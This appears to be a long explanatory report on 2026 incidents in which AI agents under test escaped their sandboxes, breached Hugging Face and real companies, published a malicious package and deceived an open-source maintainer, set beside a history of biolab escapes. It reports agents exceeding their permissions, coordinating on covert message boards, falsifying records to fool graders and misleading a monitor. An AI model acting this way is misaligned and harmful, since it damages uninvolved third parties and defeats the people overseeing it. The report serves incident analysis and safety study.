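On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents found previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets and began running their own commands on its live servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

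About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than six per cent of them used the board. But Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on it while the attack was growing, and that over 90 per cent of those joined in.

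Sharing also changed the odds of finding a flaw. Suppose that each of n agents has a chance q of finding a particular one. If they work alone, about nq of them will be able to use it. If they share every discovery, one success serves them all, and the expected number becomes

n × (1 − (1 − q)^n).

If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, on average about one agent will be able to use it if they work alone, and about 840 will if they share what they find. The one-in-a-thousand chance is invented, and no agent read everything on the board, but the example shows why it matters to isolate agents from each other as well as from the internet.

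The busiest phase of the attack ended by accident at about half past one in the morning on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones that had been coordinating the others. The investigators don't know why, but they think some outside process probably killed the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. No agent alerted a human, although a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it.

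### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face's alert system uses language models to separate real signals from noise, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible but didn't know which model the system used.

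The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, shortly after noon UTC, an alert flagged odd use of accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

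On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. As Willison points out, this was how OpenAI learned that its own models were behind the break-in. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

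OpenAI disclosed its part the next day. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI did not report the events of May and June in full until August.

The detection lag depends on where one starts counting. OpenAI discovered the link nine days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and 55 days after the first forbidden internet access in May. But if detection means that a person who could have acted saw the problem, OpenAI detected the June takeover within about a day. After that, the delay came from people who had the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

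### Tasks that may have had no solution

In all of OpenAI's attempts before the incident, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from among them. Compare the two groups task by task:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board.

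Some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models never solved may be possible but very hard. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, a larger share than the models left unsolved. Both figures can be right because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so a model could get credit for a task that had no legitimate solution.

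Hard tasks also keep agents busy for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Part of the 47-fold difference may therefore come from the time agents spent on the tasks rather than from the tasks being impossible. The sequence of events is better evidence that broken tasks mattered. The agent that probed Artifactory on 8 May, the one that wrote the first note on 12 May and the one that started the July board were all stuck on tasks they had no legitimate way to finish.

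OpenAI's own results identified the suspicious tasks, so it could have listed them before the July runs. Removing them would probably have kept many agents away from the board, but it would not have made the agents safe. A system that attacks the nearest server when it can't solve a task will eventually be given another task it can't solve. OpenAI says it is difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every problem has an intended solution, and customers also ask for things that cannot be done.

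### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, as the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the company's own investigation.

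The three investigators could not read that much material, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say it made errors that they did not catch for some time, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. They could not run the research model. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained false records, because agents had been practising ways to disguise their actions from the grader. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

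The terms of the work are another reason for caution. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

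Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They respect the researchers but object that OpenAI, which built the model, decided who would investigate and what the investigators would see, and will do so again next time. They also quote Greenblatt, who wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on its last visit, when it had fuller data. If a few more days changed the team's understanding that much, more time might change it again. But no law obliged OpenAI to let anyone in, and without the visits the public would have only the company's account of what the agents did.

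Nearly everything known about the human side of the incident comes from OpenAI. Its own documents are the source for the shared credential, the team that noticed something in May and the advice of 27 June, all of which fell outside the investigators' remit. These admissions are embarrassing, which makes them fairly credible. But a company can be honest about what happened and still leave out why, and the reasons matter most for judging whether it will happen again. Legal pressure may bring out more. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

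### Which links were ordinary error

Several links are easy to classify, and none of them required any ingenuity from the agents. Using one credential for many workloads was a poor default. The broken tasks were slips, at least in the May training runs. Not passing on what people had seen in May and June was a failure of communication, and letting the run continue on 27 June was a bad decision.

The on-call staff's decision not to stop the run on 27 June may have mattered less than it seems. When OpenAI responded on 5 July, it took the server down, repaired it and restarted the tests, and agents escaped again within hours. Stopping the run a week earlier would probably have had the same result unless somebody had also asked why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other.

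Relying on Artifactory as a barrier is harder to judge. It was a deliberate trade-off, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. A check for misconfigurations might have found nothing wrong, because the server was supposed to have internet access. A reviewer who applied Lampson's old rule, that any untrusted program a confined program calls must itself be confined, would have objected. The choice was still defensible before June. By 7 July, agents had already taken over the server once, so connecting its replacement to the same kind of test looks much more like an ordinary error.

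Even an administrator who followed every rule could not have patched the unknown flaws, because no patch existed. Agents found some in Artifactory in June, more there in July, and others at Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight separate flaws in Artifactory, so closing one still left the agents with others to find. The shared credential does not fully explain how the agents pooled their discoveries, because OpenAI removed it on 5 and 6 July and the agents had a new board within days. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory was never explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating.

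Even the skilled part of the attack depended on other people's carelessness. The 14 credentials were in a public dataset. On OpenAI's network, agents took over a machine by exploiting a recently published Linux flaw. The Black Hat talk that Willison quotes also mentions service accounts with more permissions than they needed.

Comparing the web cache episode of 26 May with the July incident gives a rough idea of how much the agents' ingenuity added. In its account of the May episode, OpenAI mentions no previously unknown flaw, only a permitted service and exposed tokens. These got the agents as far as using strangers' accounts to put their own files and programs on Hugging Face's site. In July the agents also had previously unknown flaws and a shared pool of discoveries, and they reached Hugging Face's live servers, its private code and the credentials for its internal systems.

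## The other incidents of 2026, and how far ordinary error explains them

In most of the other incidents of 2026, the agents reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open by mistake or opened on purpose. They did not need previously unknown software flaws like the ones OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face.

### An open connection at Irregular

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The 141,006 runs it reviewed included six break-ins, which count as three incidents because four of them hit the same company.

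All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional story and must break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data. Because of the misunderstanding with Irregular, the models were wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, were enough to break into the real companies.

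The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest break-ins that Anthropic found in July dated from April.

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, the company found a batch that the search had wrongly left out, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to read, and the model found the four known incidents but no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but because Anthropic used its own model to look for its models' misbehaviour, the wider search could have missed something that the first search also missed.

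### How the models behaved when their targets looked real

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without finding the hidden data. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the website and its users as real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it copied user records, deleted an account, and stopped only when the site no longer responded.

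Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had earlier reasoned that doing this to the real PyPI would be wrong, but then concluded that the internet it could see was a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour, although PyPI had no way of knowing that an AI test was behind it.

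The internal research model lost its target halfway through because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, ended up on the internet, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company's name.

In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the exercise. The command to end it did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

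In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgment that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now says that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. Part of the evidence is a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about one per cent of cases.

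Anthropic also re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing what they had just read. When it re-ran the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. The restraint that Anthropic had cited as an encouraging sign in July may therefore have been luck.

The reruns are also the best evidence on how much the prompts mattered. Opus 4.7 stopped attacking the real company in every rerun where a note from the operator said that access was prohibited. Evidence that the company was real and years old made no difference, since the model already believed that. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end a broken test without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. So ordinary mistakes in writing the instructions probably contributed,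 and adding a sentence or two to them might have prevented the Opus 4.7 case.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but it continued about as often as before. Telling it bluntly that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The real run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a warning at the top of the prompt might have had little effect by the end. These figures come from reruns that began partway through an attack, with another model simulating the computer's replies, and they may not match what a model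 would do from a fresh start.

### A permitted connection at AISI

AISI's incident started when it decided to allow internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

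In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had reasoned that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably real, but it apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

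On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. An agent that didn't use Tor might have continued for longer.

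The agents exceeded their permissions, as an office cleaner with a key to every room would by reading the files, but none of them broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to. According to OpenAI (2026), they were allowed to attack the simulated networks and nothing outside them. The prompt listed the networks in scope and named some systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet.

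The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, points out that AISI published its exact prompt. After reading it, he thinks the models found loopholes in the rules and didn't break any. That is fair about the models' general use of the internet, but less convincing about their inventing people to deceive a maintainer, which few human testers would have thought the rules allowed.

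Some of the prompts were also wrong. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, agents on the harder network sometimes received the instructions for the easier one, which made the task look impossible within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with the right instructions, so the wrong prompts can't fully explain it.

The comparison between models supports this. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with other models. Weaker models may not have got far enough to take such actions, so their clean record doesn't show that they were better behaved. Still, it shows that an open connection alone doesn't lead to an attack.

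One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. At OpenAI, agents had needed a shared server to exchange messages, but at AISI they could do so over the public internet.

### Smaller cases and earlier warnings

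On 4 August, the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which one of its models had broken into a real website from Irregular's test environment. The details are almost the same as in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case: the model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, a misconfiguration had left access open, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model needed only a basic security flaw to get in. Irregular had told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. On 5 August, Meta confirmed its own lapse at Irregular and called it identical to Anthropic's.

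Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counted at least four such disclosures in a month, but the failures were less independent than that count suggests. Six incidents at three companies happened in environments from the same contractor: Anthropic's four, OpenAI's website and Meta's case.

In Anthropic's cases, though, the models got online by different routes. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise, and the other two models went through connected machines. A quick check of one machine might have missed some of these routes.

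In September, Fortune (2026) reported another OpenAI case, in which agents hijacked a German wiki and used it as a message board. No US law required OpenAI to disclose it. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report serious incidents, or two days for the most severe ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

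Anthropic had seen warnings in the spring. One of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had used its access to running programs to search for users' credentials, which Anthropic classes as a less severe form of the same recklessness. In early April the company began a large effort to improve its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Its least restricted models were running in these evaluations, and it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

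The company also looked for lapses in its recent internal tests. It found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Outsiders rarely hear about near misses like these.

OpenAI reported more incidents in November. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal research model that lost the proxy connecting its sandbox to the network. The model then wrote its own networking code and probed cloud services to try to reach the internet. A different model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes.

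### What outsiders have checked

Nearly all of this information comes from the organisations that had the lapses. The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the new models. That is hard to believe of AISI, because it has no model to sell and its report embarrasses it. Anthropic's change of mind also makes its account more credible, because a company that wanted to protect its product would have kept blaming the contractor's settings.

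Both organisations promised an independent review by METR. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI said in August that it was still settling the scope of its review. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included neither review.

In October, METR published a different and much smaller piece of work about Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on the risk report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and it made no redactions.

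METR also runs agents in tests, and in August it said that a first scan of its records had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). This suggests that such lapses are not inevitable, but a first scan is weak evidence, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

### Sorting the incidents

*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) separates cases where an agent found a vulnerability from cases where people had left access open. The table sorts eight of the year's incidents similarly and also shows who noticed each one.

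| Incident | Opening that people left | New technical flaw needed? | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Open internet path at Irregular; a command to end the test that did not work | No | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Open internet path at Irregular; a fictional target with a real company's name | No | Anthropic, on 24 July, from old transcripts |
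| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise that gave real internet access | No | PyPI removed the package within an hour; Anthropic found the cause on 24 July |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Target machines with internet access; a target that shut down in mid-test | No | Anthropic, on 24 July, from old transcripts |
| OpenAI: real website | Open internet path at Irregular; a fictional target with a real site's name | No | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
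| Meta: internal model | Misconfigured sandbox at Irregular | No, by Meta's description | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Internet access granted on purpose, with no clear limits on its use; some wrong prompts | No | AISI's general monitoring, on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | A package server connected to the internet; a shared credential; warnings that did not reach the right people | Yes, several | Hugging Face caught the intrusion first; OpenAI found the link on 20 July |

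Seven of the eight incidents needed no new technical flaw. In six of those, a thorough check of the network before the test should have found the opening. In the seventh, at AISI, the agents' unrestricted internet access was not hidden, but somebody could have asked whether agents this capable still needed it. So "mostly ordinary error" describes well how the agents got online. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

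Ordinary error partly explains even the Hugging Face case. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its answers revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", both at OpenAI and in the outside software it relied on. This is a politician's reading of a company's letter, but it fits what OpenAI has admitted about the shared credential and the missed warnings.

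Late discovery was mostly an ordinary failure too. Anthropic's automated reviews generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. But adding a monitor might not have been enough. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about one per cent of the actions, because it treated the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated as true. It flagged about 50 per cent when the model's reasoning was removed. Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

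Several of the incidents also involved a mistake in the task itself, unrelated to the network. A target had shut down, a command did not work or a prompt described the wrong exercise, so the task was broken or looked impossible. Agents that can finish a task, or give up on it, have less reason to look elsewhere. Broken tasks are probably among the easiest problems to fix, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution before running it.

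Ordinary error explains much less of what the agents did once they were online. The open connection allowed Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package, but it does not explain why the model spent hundreds of actions trying to register an account, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number, after it had considered that the target might be real. Most of these incidents required both human mistakes and models that continued after their targets began to look real.

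The optimistic view that the human mistakes are easier to fix is probably right for the weaker of these models. The reruns suggest that a clear instruction, a sealed network and a way to give up would have been enough for Opus 4.7 and the research model. For Mythos 5, only the sealed network looks like a dependable fix.

### Do tests without safeguards show anything about normal use?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that these incidents show AI systems going rogue. Stokel-Walker quotes her in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The testers had chosen models that were good at breaking into computers, removed the filters and told them to attack something. Mitchell worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incidents.

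Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It ran the filters from its public models on three of the transcripts and found that they would have blocked all three during the opening instructions, before the model had done anything. It also says cyber tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

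These are good reasons not to use the frequency of lapses in these tests to estimate how often a customer's assistant would lapse. They are less reassuring about much stronger systems, because developers will use and test those systems long before any customer does, often with fewer protections. METR's January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing a model just before its release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own incident, warning that capable agents may cause harm in internal research or other settings with privileged access.

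Developers are already using strong agents in this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents they use internally. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Some of Anthropic's partners also work with Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, so these conditions occur outside tests at other organizations too.

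The behaviour also doesn't depend on an instruction to hack. The first agent to leave a note on OpenAI's package server was looking for a protein database file. Anthropic built simulated software engineering and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60 per cent of runs. That figure probably overstates the problem, since Anthropic designed the tasks to be impossible within the rules and the surroundings really were simulated. But people also give agents impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI did in May.

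Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour at several developers may mean it is hard to eliminate rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it and still can't. The shared test environment at Irregular weakens the argument a little, because some of the similarity comes from the same faulty set-up. But the Hugging Face and AISI cases happened elsewhere and involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

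## Escapes from biological laboratories

Biologists have spent half a century trying to prevent the kinds of mistake that let AI agents onto the internet in 2026. A bacterium can't plan its escape, so the record of laboratory escapes shows what ordinary error can cause on its own. That record also comes from a field with licences, inspections and compulsory reporting, which most AI testing lacks.

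A laboratory's biosafety level specifies the protective measures it must have. The scale runs from level 1, for organisms that pose little danger, to level 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm. Of the 230 organisations on its register at the end of 2024, 181 were approved to work at level 3 and eight at level 4. Dangerous work usually takes place inside a ventilated cabinet, which is the primary barrier, and the laboratory around it is a secondary barrier.

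Work at the upper levels is slow and awkward. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) explains that protective clothing restricts movement and procedures are strict, so researchers often kill a pathogen first and study what remains at level 2. This step, called inactivation, saves a lot of effort, but everyone at level 2 then depends on somebody else having done it properly.

### Steps that people skipped or never checked

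In 1979, workers at a Soviet bioweapons plant in Sverdlovsk removed a filter for cleaning, and after a miscommunication nobody replaced it. The plant was preparing anthrax for use in missiles, and some of it escaped. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) gives the Soviet count of 96 cases and 66 deaths, while Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, put the deaths above 100. The authorities covered up the cause, and *Science* published an investigation of the outbreak as late as 1994.

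The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in three places within nine months. In August 2003, a graduate student in Singapore caught it while working on a different virus, because the samples contained both viruses. Investigators found poor records, missing or defective equipment and problems with the air filters, and the student had received too little training. The student exposed 84 other people, none of whom caught the disease. In December, a researcher at a military institute in Taiwan became infected and exposed 74 people.

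SARS did spread after the third lapse, in Beijing in April 2004. At least two researchers caught it after handling samples whose inactivation had failed. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, list 11 cases and 747 people exposed. According to Manheim and Lewis, the first case identified was one researcher's mother, who died.

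At Pirbright in England, a laboratory that worked on foot-and-mouth disease treated its waste water with citric acid. People knew the acid didn't make the water safe, so old pipes carried it to a second, final treatment. In August 2007 the virus reached nearby farms, very probably through leaks in those pipes. Herds at four sites were slaughtered, and restrictions on British meat exports lasted for months. Blacksell and colleagues class this as an engineering failure, the only one among the 16 escapes they found, but the pipes leaked because nobody had properly inspected or maintained them.

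Failed inactivation also caused the case that went undetected longest. In 2015, Dugway Proving Ground, a US military site in Utah, discovered that it had been shipping live anthrax as dead. Almost 200 laboratories around the world had received live samples over 12 years, though nobody is known to have fallen ill. In June 2014, a procedural error at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Georgia led to a possible exposure to anthrax. The same year, CDC scientists swapped two sets of Ebola samples and sent live virus to a lower-level laboratory.

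A warning had come ten years earlier, in 2004, when researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax they believed was dead, and 49 of the mice quickly died. Injecting the mice was, in effect, the first proper test of whether the inactivation had worked.

The largest escape came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China. In mid-2019, the factory used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that also infects people. In November 2020, Reuters reported more than 6,000 positive tests, and the eventual count was 10,528 infections.

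In Beijing and at Pirbright, the first sign of an escape was a sick person or animal outside the laboratory. Similarly, Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. A laboratory has little reason to look for an escape if it doesn't know its barrier has failed.

### What the records count

These cases show how containment fails but not how often. Canada is one of the few countries with a national surveillance system dedicated to laboratory exposures, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses the system's latest data. The table lists these data alongside the other main records.

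| Source | What it counts | Main result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksell and colleagues | Published infections and escapes worldwide, 2000–2021 | 309 infections, 8 deaths and 16 escapes; procedural errors caused 69.3% of the infections | Anything nobody published; exposures that infected nobody |
| Manheim and Lewis | Publicly known accidents and deliberate uses involving the most dangerous pathogens, 1975–2016 | 71 events | Secret programmes; most events outside the US; commoner infections |
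| Klotz | Incident reports to two US government programmes, 2009–2015 and 2004–2017 | Human error in 594 of 749 incidents (79.3%) and 86 of 128 (67.2%) | Incidents nobody noticed or reported |
| Tran and colleagues | Compulsory reports from licensed Canadian laboratories, 2024 | 71 exposures affecting 132 people, with one confirmed infection; human factors in 62% | Unlicensed laboratories; the number of people at risk |
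| Federal Select Agent Program | US reports of the release of listed pathogens and toxins, 2024 | 273 releases, 231 of them with occupational exposure; no illness | Pathogens not on the list; how often each cause occurred |

The three sources that sort incidents by cause all put human error first, at between 62 and 79 per cent. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they define error differently. In Blacksell and colleagues' review, about 214 infections came from procedural errors, and 150 of those involved a single type of Salmonella, mostly from one outbreak in US teaching and clinical laboratories. Without that type, the share falls to

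(214 − 150) / (309 − 154) ≈ 41 per cent.

But the review counts needle pricks, spills, splashes and broken vials separately from human error. Including them, as Klotz would, brings the share back up to about 75 per cent.

Most incidents also have more than one cause. The Canadian laboratories named an average of 2.35 root causes per exposure. Equipment contributed to 34 per cent of exposures, poor training to 32 per cent and poor communication to 25 per cent. More careful staff might therefore not have prevented all of the 62 per cent of exposures to which human factors contributed.

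Incident reports also favor errors that are easy to notice, since a researcher who notices a needle prick may miss a faulty seal. Klotz looked at 11 infections in the reports to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found a confirmed human error behind only three. For the other eight, neither the infected workers nor their laboratories knew what had happened. Klotz thinks human error was probably involved in many of them, which is reasonable, but there is much less evidence on the causes of actual infections than on the causes of visible accidents such as dropped plates.

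All the public counts are too low, probably by a lot. In an anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012, laboratory workers reported between 74 and 95 infections beyond the three already public, which, if accurate, means only 3 or 4 per cent had become known. Manheim and Lewis note that a published review based on medical papers contained only three of their 71 events. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice Blacksell and colleagues' total. The three extra years probably explain only part of the difference.

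Even official totals depend on which cases the regulator counts. The US programme says that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from work with its listed agents in regulated laboratories. Yet a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague in 2009 after a laboratory infection. The programme exempts some weakened strains from its rules, so both statements can be true if the researcher was infected with one of those strains.

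The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the harm they do. Lanzhou accounts for more than 99 per cent of the human cases in the escapes for which Blacksell and colleagues give a figure. Someone who had studied only the other 15 escapes would not have known that one that large was possible.

### Whether reforms lowered the rate

Some reforms almost certainly worked, such as ending mouth pipetting, in which researchers drew liquids into glass tubes by mouth. An early study of 50 laboratory typhoid infections identified the route in 23 cases, and mouth pipetting caused 16 of those. A mechanical pipette removes that route even if the person using it is careless. For much the same reason, Klotz recommends using blunt plastic needles to move liquids between containers.

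Laboratory infections also seem to have become rarer over the long run. A survey of about 5,000 US laboratories, published in 1951, found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, and the US bioweapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. Blacksell and colleagues see signs of a decline in a crude comparison with studies like these, but they warn that voluntary reporting may bias their own figures.

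The trend over the past two decades is less clear. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) lists 639 US release reports for 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year. The 273 reports in 2024 are three times that yearly average, but 190 of them came from organisations outside the register, including clinical laboratories that find a dangerous pathogen in a patient's sample. Manheim and Lewis think that better reporting explains the growth in reports up to the middle of the last decade, and that the true number of events held steady or fell.

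Infections might be a better measure, since they are harder to overlook. The reports from 2004 to 2010 included 11, about 1.6 a year. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded one sick worker in 2023, from 215 release reports, and none in 2024. If the old rate had continued and infections occurred independently, the chance of seeing no more than one in two years would still be about 18 per cent. The older count may also include people who never felt ill. The improvement may well be real, but these numbers aren't enough to establish it.

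In Canada, by contrast, laboratories reported 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024, up from an average of 55.5 between 2016 and 2023. The difference is not statistically significant, and Tran and colleagues suggest that it may reflect laboratories' growing familiarity with the reporting system.

The CDC's response to its errors of 2014 shows another difficulty, which is measuring whether safety reforms work. Its director at the time, Tom Frieden, appointed internal and external advisory groups on laboratory safety and said that "mistakes are human and that's why we have these safety protocols in place". Muoio (2016), in *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*, reported an encouraging result for the following year. But the Select Agent Program says work in its regulated laboratories has caused no illness among the public since 2003. That measure was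 already zero before the reforms, so it could not have shown an improvement.

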